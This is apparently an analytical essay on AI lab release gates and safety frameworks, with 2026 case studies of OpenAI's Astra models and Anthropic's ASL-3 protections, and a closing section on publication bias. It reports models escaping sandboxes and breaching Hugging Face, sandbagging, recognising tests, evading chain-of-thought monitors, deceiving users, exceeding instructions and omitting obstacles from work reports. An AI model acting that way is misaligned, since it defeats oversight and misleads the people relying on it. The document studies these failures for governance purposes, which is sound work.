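Next, OpenAI sets the thresholds. A model has High cyber capability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Testers can design tests around these definitions, but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves the description of the threat that each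 threshold is based on.

Staff then run automated tests for which they have set indicative scores in advance. They give the model the best available tools and use a version that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get past refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of it. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a study by outsiders. Testers have a good deal of discretion, and if they don't try hard enough, a dangerous model can look safe.

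The group receives the test results in a Capabilities Report, but it doesn't have to follow the scores. It uses "holistic judgment", which lets it consider weaknesses in the tests. It may decide that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or it may ask for more evidence.

When the evidence is unclear, a release gate holds a model back only if the group deciding on release needs convincing that the model is safe, rather than that it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The company went further with its Astra model. It announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened its controls before it reached a firm conclusion on September 1 (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

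If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, show how well the safeguard works and estimate the remaining risk. They have to consider both malicious users and a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. For malicious users, they might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch what gets through, or that only trusted people have access. For misalignment, they might argue that the model can't carry out the harm on its own, that it reliably follows instructions, or that its surroundings keep it from doing damage.

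The group judges whether all this is sufficient and tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a quick repair over a long delay. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

If the leadership approves, the model moves forward, though its release may be limited. For example, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. A released model may have to go through the gate again if OpenAI lets customers retrain it, publishes its weights or adds major features. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model must go through the gate when this is unclear.

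### What has to stop

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all look for dangerous abilities and assess safeguards, but they attach different consequences to what they find.

| Finding | Training | Use inside the company | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Continues under stronger security | No separate gate | Waits for safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI: High, cyber | Continues under stronger security | Large-scale use waits for safeguards against misalignment | Waits for safeguards against misuse |
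| OpenAI: Critical, any category | Halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Needs safeguards | Needs safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | Google recommends a level of security | Large-scale use waits for a review if the level concerns AI research | Waits until Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic: any threshold | No automatic stop | No automatic stop, but Anthropic reports on the riskiest models | No automatic stop; executives decide and give their reasons |

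OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which requires a halt, is the strictest in the table, but AI Lab Watch noted that the company had not yet specified the safeguards that would end the halt. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the standard itself and deciding that it has met that standard.

The halt could also come late for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's early sign of Critical capability is an AI research scientist that is better than humans. Its late sign is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited for the late sign before halting, the acceleration it was worried about would already have gone on for months.

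Google's critical capability levels mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. In September 2025 it extended its reviews beyond public releases to include large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. Its first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the controls each level required. It also specified in advance the tests that would show when a model needed the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced those tests and instead required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold for the next level. In February 2026 it stopped listing controls for future models, calling such lists "overly rigid". It now recommends that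 developers make a "strong argument" that risk is contained.

If a model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, the developer's argument should cover the risks from users and from people who might steal the model. If a model has extensive access to sensitive systems, the developer should argue that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. If a model reaches the threshold for automated research, the argument should cover state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the model itself.

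These arguments are recommendations to the industry, so Anthropic may go ahead without making them. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in two situations that depend on its rivals, though it can pause at any time. It concedes that developers may disagree about what a good argument looks like, and says outside bodies would ideally judge the arguments.

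### Inside the company

If a lab has a gate only at public release, it can run its most capable model internally for months. The model may have access to the lab's code, its computers and the training of later models, and filters built for customers do little to control that access. Someone could steal the weights, or the model could act on its own. If the model also speeds up research, the lab may reach the next threshold before it has safeguards for the current one.

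In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the sandbox's limits. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safety system around it.

Even a gate before internal use can come too late, since a model can do damage while the lab is still testing it. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Any lab that matches its precautions to a model's estimated ability can make this mistake, and early in training it may have little evidence for the estimate.

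OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader rule for any model at least as capable as the company's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of these models and in all their evaluations that involve tools. It no longer has to decide that a particular run is dangerous before monitoring it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models.

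OpenAI also added a gate before wide internal use. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models have to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them more broadly as coding agents.

OpenAI has since proposed an even earlier gate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

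These early gates also hinder safety research, because researchers need to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. When OpenAI paused many of its Astra workloads in August, it gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure environments.

Anthropic relies more on disclosure for internal models. Its February policy covered internal models that it judged to pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, these included any model it used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic had 30 days from that judgement to publish a discussion of the risk. It revised its rules for such updates in May. Disclosure lets staff and outsiders object, but the model can keep running in the meantime.

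### The grey zone

Anthropic could not tell from its biology tests whether the risk was low or high. Karnofsky calls this gap in the evidence the grey zone, and he expects labs to spend a long time in it. Anthropic was in the grey zone when it turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and was still there more than nine months later.

A natural reply is that a lab should hold a model back whenever it cannot rule out danger. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm from promoting a dangerous model without safeguards, and D the cost of holding it back. If holding it back prevents the harm, the lab should do so when

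qL > D, or q > D/L

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, the lab should hold the model back whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A lab in the grey zone can rarely claim to be 99% sure that its model is safe, so it shouldn't wait for proof of danger before holding the model back.

This works well when the gate demands filters or better monitoring. Karnofsky's objection is to stopping development altogether. He thinks that if one lab paused on ambiguous evidence, most people would see it as crying wolf, while rivals kept building similar models. The pause would then prevent much less than L and set the lab back far more than adding filters would, so the lab would need stronger evidence to justify it. Adding safeguards early is easier to defend, and it does not require settling whether the model is dangerous.

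### The cost of a finding

The same formula shows why a lab's own decision may be too lenient. The lab bears most of the loss from a delay, but most of the victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. Suppose again that L is 100 times D, but the lab bears only a fiftieth of the harm. If the lab counted only its own losses, it would hold the model back when q is above 50%, while society as a whole would want it held back when q is above 1%.

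This is the pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic, and it can affect the result without anyone lying. Testers can stop trying to improve a low score, or a committee can give more weight to the reassuring tests. The incentive is strongest when the evidence is weak, but it doesn't always decide the outcome. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development and release.

One remedy is to reduce the consequences of the finding. Anthropic removed its automatic stops partly for this reason, and it can now write in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous without having to halt work. That should make the reports more honest, but it also means that an honest report may not change what the company does.

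Anthropic tried a different remedy in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required a written case on the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A lab that will do the work either way has less reason to argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is practical when the work is a report, but few labs would halt training without first deciding that the threshold had been crossed. A lab could also let someone with no stake in the launch make that decision, provided that person can see the evidence.

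### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can spoil the result by deliberately scoring low on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving well on an alignment test and differently afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results. Ivanov cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In that card, the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

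OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The test mostly measured what the model could do on instruction, and gives little evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. Still, a low score on a dangerous task is less reassuring if the model could have faked it. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should find methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. The second option works only if they have some idea of how much ability the model might be hiding.

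Good behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a honeypot test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that was better at spotting traps could get the same result.

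Test results would leave some doubt even if the model never recognised a test. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A lab that saw 3,000 clean runs could not exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. This also assumes that the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated its system card to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

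Labs can make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial auditing, in which people look for hidden problems. Real use gives more natural evidence, but only after the lab has let the model start working. That is a good reason to start with a few users and limited access, so that an early mistake does less damage.

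### Fixed scores or judgement

A lab could avoid some of these arguments by publishing a test and a score at which it must halt the model. Outsiders could check whether it had followed the rule, and executives would have less room to reinterpret it on launch day. But tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. It also had experts lead tests against a hardened browser and operating system, and based its Critical finding on the evidence as a whole.

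Sometimes a policy requires a number that nobody can measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model grew six times in scale. A year later, the company disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. The rule was poor, but it was exact enough for Anthropic to identify and report a specific shortfall. That would be much harder to do if the rule had only required a "strong argument".

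Experts can respond to a new kind of attack or a misleading score. But two honest committees can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and outsiders usually see only a summary of that evidence. OpenAI already sets indicative scores in advance and lets a committee depart from them. It also promises to publish the reasoning behind major deployments. If it published the scores before testing too, outsiders could see how often the committee overruled them and whether it usually did so in favour of release.

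## Release gates under test, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stronger protections because it could no longer show that its ordinary ones were enough. In August and September 2026 OpenAI delayed one model and then shelved another. Each decision had drawbacks for the lab, and outsiders can compare each with what the lab had published beforehand.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

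A rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required it to apply its ASL-3 protections, one set against misuse and another against theft of the model weights, unless it could make the case that a model was far enough below the next threshold. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that threshold was the ability to give significant help to people who have basic technical training.

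Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not show to be below the threshold for ASL-3 protections, though the company did not conclude that the model had crossed it. Anthropic released the model on May 22, 2025 with those protections switched on and called the step precautionary.

Anthropic relied mainly on Constitutional Classifiers to guard against misuse. It trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and they cover only a narrow range of weapons-related uses. Someone also had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved.

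To guard against theft of its model weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are enormous files, so a limit slows a thief down and gives security staff time to notice. As a hypothetical example, a thief who could move 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to take a 1-terabyte model.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it had to stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought such employees were outside its scope, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met that less demanding standard even without the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic had to meet the standard by the launch, and it changed the requirement about a week beforehand by rewording this part of the policy.

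The gate did not visibly delay Claude Opus 4. The main burden was staff time, though the classifiers also annoyed customers whose harmless requests they blocked. Karnofsky is unsure whether resistance to this kind of jailbreak was worth all the effort put into it.

The rule required protection whenever Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, so the activation was not a false alarm, even though Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later. That lack of evidence counts against a hope behind the early safety frameworks that a lab crossing a threshold would have evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that labs would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade everyone else.

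This gate's requirements were also manageable for Anthropic. Meeting the requirement for the next level of protection probably meant a pause, and Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026, before it had declared any model over the relevant threshold. The ASL-3 case is good evidence that the company will do months of tedious engineering because a rule requires it, but it is little evidence of whether the company would follow a rule that stopped its work.

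### Astra and the two-week pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a stricter rule for models with Critical capability, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

People described this rule differently once it mattered. Fortune (2026) wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment". These are different obligations, because a company can slow down or add safeguards without pausing development.

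OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and its later tests strengthened the case. OpenAI found that Astra, while working on the benchmark that replaced ExploitBench, discovered two more previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In the expert-led tests, it built a complete attack that took control of the underlying computer when a browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

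The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have used the word "many" to argue for the lower rating of High, but it chose the stricter rating.

OpenAI links the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach rather than to this finding. On September 1 it wrote that, after the breach, it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, to harden its training infrastructure. Astra was not involved in the breach. According to the system card, the suspicion about Astra arose "soon after" the first new controls.

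The suspicion led to narrower measures. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began encrypting and isolating the model more heavily. It also extended monitoring from Astra's training and tests to every use of the model with tools. If the monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is a small release gate that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

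OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, until August 28. On September 1 it declared Astra Critical, and on September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The table compares these steps with the framework. The judgements in the last column are based on OpenAI's own account, since outsiders could not inspect the controls.

| What the framework required at Critical | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
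|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Stopped Astra work that fell short of new controls, and let other Astra work continue | Only if the halt began with the formal finding, or if the new controls were already the specification |
| Protect the model during development | Isolated and encrypted it, monitored its use of tools, and added alignment tests before internal use | Apparently |
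| Sufficiently minimise the risk from malicious users before release | Trained it to refuse more attacks, added classifiers and restricted the strongest cyber functions | Plausibly |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk from the model's own actions before release | Trained and tested it for alignment, and monitored outside use | Uncertain, because the monitoring has known gaps |

### Did OpenAI halt?

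OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra in response to the Critical finding. On August 18 it reported that a significant number of workloads remained paused, but that some Astra training and tests met the new requirements and were going ahead.

OpenAI can defend this in two ways. The first is that the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until September 1. By then it had written its new requirements, so it had no reason to halt. This reading fits the rule's wording, but it lets a lab keep training a model it suspects is Critical, write the standard in the meantime and then make the formal finding, so that the required halt lasts zero days. In Astra's case, the large training run had restarted four days before OpenAI announced the finding.

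The better defence is that the controls OpenAI imposed on August 7 were the specification, so any work that met them could continue. That would be a sensible gate, because it would stop dangerous work while letting researchers keep studying the model. But the defence is hard to verify, because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard before it needed one. In a single post on September 1, it announced that Astra was Critical, described the safeguards such a model needs and judged that Astra had them.

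OpenAI probably did not breach the framework, and it acted before it was certain, which is more than the text required. Still, someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected a longer and more complete stop.

### Did the safeguards justify the release?

For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in eight attempts about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult prompts. It also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts. The restriction on advanced cyber work probably mattered more than the refusal rate, because an attacker who gets past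 an ordinary account's refusals still has to get past the other safeguards.

The risk from the model's own actions is harder to assess. OpenAI wants two layers of defence, a well-aligned model and monitors that catch it if it misbehaves. To test the model's alignment, OpenAI put Astra in the middle of an office task just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of its actions. Astra could stop or look for a safer way. OpenAI counted it as a failure if the model retried much the same command or exploited a weakness to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

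The second layer, monitoring, had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI answers that alignment is the main protection and monitoring an extra one, but then more depends on the alignment tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The newsletter Transformer quotes an OpenAI employee who works on monitoring and was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety work it didn't like. OpenAI's broader tests point the other way, but this one employee's worry shows that people close to the evidence disagreed about a judgement the framework leaves to the company.

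OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitor for outside use can also stop customers' legitimate tasks, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the restrictions block some work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems. The release came 27 days after the first warning, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that time was delay, because the company had not announced a launch date.

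### GPT-6.1 Astra and its unpublished bar

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier that day that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

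OpenAI did not say which bar it meant. The Preparedness Framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none for deception. Deception matters under the framework when a model is dangerous for another reason, because OpenAI then has to show that the model won't cause severe harm on its own. If GPT-6.1 Astra had Critical cyber capability, as GPT-6 Astra did, the framework's ordinary release gate could have stopped its release. OpenAI had also written on September 1 that it held models with these capabilities to "a very high standard for alignment".

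Another candidate is the alignment tests that OpenAI had recently added before wide internal use. Jain's explanation also fits these tests, since she wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Or OpenAI may simply have refused to release a model that behaved worse than the one it would replace.

Outsiders knew in advance roughly what OpenAI was testing. The system card for GPT-6 Astra had reported results on staying within authorised scope and respecting security restrictions. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the sister model GPT-6.1 Terra, had separate entries for respecting warnings and for avoiding deceptive interactions with users. But OpenAI does not appear to have published before September 28 what score on any such test would stop a release.

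This gap also bothered several of the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how OpenAI had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect the maker to sell. The comparison is fair, but it works partly because brakes must meet published standards that the carmaker did not write. Baronchelli also noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

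OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it expected the model to be a major improvement. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the largest expected gains were in handling tasks without human help. Those gains may be connected to the misbehavior, since a model that rarely stops to ask is more useful on long tasks but also more likely to exceed its authority. Cancelling the model was a real sacrifice, but a smaller one because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before. A lab with nothing else to sell would have had a stronger reason to lower its standards.

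### What changed by GPT-6.2

OpenAI released its next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, with a system card dated November 17. If it counts as the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than expected, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for the release.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes point by point through the card's safety overview, which compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models performed similarly on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests.

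Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse at reporting obstacles, a fault at least related to the deception Jain described. This suggests that the standard for release was not simply to be no worse than the last released model. The fault may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, and stronger safeguards may have made up for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was not hiding the subject. But OpenAI published no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the standard changed.

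Mowshowitz adds that similar scores may be bad news, because if newer models are better at spotting tests and can do more damage when they misbehave, a model has to score better than its predecessor to be equally safe. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with High capability in AI self-improvement, so the company was accepting roughly the same measured alignment in a more capable model.

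### Could an outsider have predicted the decisions?

One way to check a written gate is to imagine giving an outsider the rule and the lab's test results, then asking them to predict what the lab will do next.

The outsider would probably have been right about Claude Opus 4. The policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and the company could no longer meet it. The outsider would have been somewhat unsure how ambiguous the results had to be and which insiders the security had to stop, but the direction and the main consequence were clear.

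The outsider would have predicted trouble in development and extra safeguards for Astra. They could not have worked out from the framework that the suspicion would stop only some of the work, or that four weeks of improvements would be enough. Someone who took "halt" literally would have been too pessimistic about the launch.

Of the three release decisions, the one on GPT-6.1 Astra had the least exact rule behind it, and the rule was little help in predicting the outcome. OpenAI had just released a Critical model whose monitoring had admitted weaknesses, so a reader of the framework might well have expected it to release Astra with more monitoring and tighter limits. OpenAI shelved Astra instead, which was the most restrictive of the three decisions.

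A lab can evidently show restraint without a precise rule. A sensible committee will sometimes find a problem that no one thought to write down, and it would be unreasonable to release a deceptive model just because the framework had no threshold for deception. But customers, rivals and legislators can't rely on discretion as they can on a rule. The same committee could have called the same results acceptable, and nobody outside the lab would have known there was a decision to make.

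### Rule or incident?

There is a good case that written rules caused much of the restraint. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections before any disaster, and it had prepared them because it would need them under its policy. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached High capability in biology, the company set out stronger safeguards and security controls under its framework. With Astra, OpenAI said that the extra monitoring of all tool use dated from the August 7 finding. The framework had also given staff who were worried about Astra a recognised category to put it in and a list of the steps that had to follow. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

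The two-week pause is better evidence for the other explanation. It followed a breach by other models, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High, a level at which the framework let training continue under stronger security, so the rule can't account for the whole pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in the three weeks before the August 7 announcement. After those escapes, OpenAI had reason to stop and repair its systems whatever its framework required, and some reason to let the public see it doing so.

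OpenAI's statements don't settle the matter, but they make it harder to give the framework sole credit. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its chief scientist described a need to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that the pause had come after the incident and was meant to harden the infrastructure. These accounts are compatible if the safeguards were already under way and the breach made them urgent.

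Incidents alone are not enough to make a lab pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that every major lab had reported recent cyber incidents, but only OpenAI had announced a pause. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. The most likely explanation for what happened in August is that the breach led OpenAI to stop the training, and the framework then shaped what it did with Astra, including which work could resume and what the released model could do.

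Publicity explains less about these decisions than it might seem to. OpenAI itself announced its suspicion about Astra and, according to a White House official, voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The announcement was not purely a sacrifice, because a warning that a model may be able to break into hardened systems also advertises the model. OpenAI had already decided to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra when the newspaper story appeared, so the press may have forced the company to explain itself in September, but it did not force the cancellation. Without the story, the public might never have known that a gate had stopped a model between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

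## Publishing negative and unfavourable results

Labs that announce their good results and keep quiet about the bad ones give outsiders too favourable a picture, even if everything they publish is true. OpenAI, for example, kept quiet about the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper reported it. Scientists call this kind of selective reporting publication bias, and most of their remedies make researchers commit to publishing before they know what they will find.

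### Deciding before the result is known

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. A test catches the flaw 80% of the time if it is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time if it isn't. The lab has promised to run the test once and publish whatever it finds. If the result is clean, the chance that the model is flawed falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

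Another lab has made no promise. It can run three independent tests and publish only a clean one. A flawed model has a 49% chance of passing at least one of them (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), and a sound model is almost certain to pass one (1 − 0.1³ = 0.999). Once this lab publishes a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

(0.3 × 0.488) / (0.3 × 0.488 + 0.7 × 0.999) ≈ 17%

The second lab's model is almost twice as likely to be flawed, although both labs published the same thing and neither lied. The table gives other cases with the same test.

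| What the lab does | What readers see | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one test and has to publish it | Clean | 9% |
| Runs up to three tests and publishes only a clean one | Clean | 17% |
| Runs up to ten tests and publishes only a clean one | Clean | 28% |
| Runs three tests and has to publish them all | Three clean | 0.5% |
| Runs three tests and has to publish them all | Two clean, one alarm | 14% |
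| Runs three tests and has to publish them all | One clean, two alarms | 86% |

If a lab can run ten tests and publish only a clean result, that result barely lowers readers' estimate of the risk from their initial 30%. Running many tests is a problem only if the lab can hide some of them. A lab that runs three tests and publishes all the results can lower that estimate much further than a lab that runs one.

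Real tests of one model overlap, so three tries would help a lab less than the calculation suggests. But the lab can also vary the prompts, the scoring and the version of the model, which may give it dozens of tries. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally look harder for a fault in the test when the score is bad than when it is good.

A promise to publish binds a lab only if the lab makes it before seeing the result. After that, a lab with a clean result gives up nothing by promising, and a lab with a bad one has a reason not to promise. Committing early also helps an honest lab. If outsiders can't tell whether the lab ran one test or picked the best of three, they should put the chance of a flaw somewhere between 9% and 17%, even if it ran only one.

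An early promise also lets readers learn something when a lab publishes nothing. If they know that the lab ran the test once, they can infer that the test raised an alarm, which puts the chance of a flaw at 77%. If they think the lab is equally likely to have run the test or not, its silence raises the chance only to 41%. A lab with bad news therefore benefits from keeping its testing plans vague.

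### Preregistration, registered reports and registries

Preregistration means filing a dated plan, with the hypothesis and the analysis, before collecting the data. It stops researchers from changing the hypothesis to fit the results, or at least lets readers detect the change, but it doesn't by itself make anyone publish.

In a registered report, researchers send a journal their plan, reviewers criticise it, and the journal decides whether to accept the study before anyone has the results. The journal can't then reject the paper because the findings are dull, so the researchers don't need a striking result to get published.

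AI labs usually publish on their own websites, so journal acceptance matters less to them. A lab could still list every test it intends to run and then report on each, including those it abandoned. Medical registries work roughly like this for clinical trials. A fixed reporting schedule is simpler because it only requires the lab to publish something by a set date, but the lab still chooses what to include.

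In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel (2021) compared all 71 psychology registered reports that tested hypotheses and were published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Scheel looked only at the first hypothesis in each, which was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists are not right 96% of the time, so much of that gap probably exists because researchers writing ordinary papers leave out failures or find patterns in noise. Some of it may exist because researchers choose registered reports when they doubt the hypothesis, for example to recheck somebody else's surprising result. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the studies weren't randomly assigned to a format.

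### Clinical trials under a legal duty

Sponsors of medical trials often fail to publish results on time even when the law requires it. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 under the rule that put the law into effect (*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2020). Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

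Europe did only slightly better with a newer law. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that, of the first 234 trials, sponsors published substantive results on time for 116, late for 20 and not at all for 98. Bruckner's team also found 47 supposed results documents that lacked data on the main outcomes, the number of participants or both. Regulators apparently never opened them. An AI lab whose standard sets only a deadline could likewise meet it by publishing a document with nothing useful in it.

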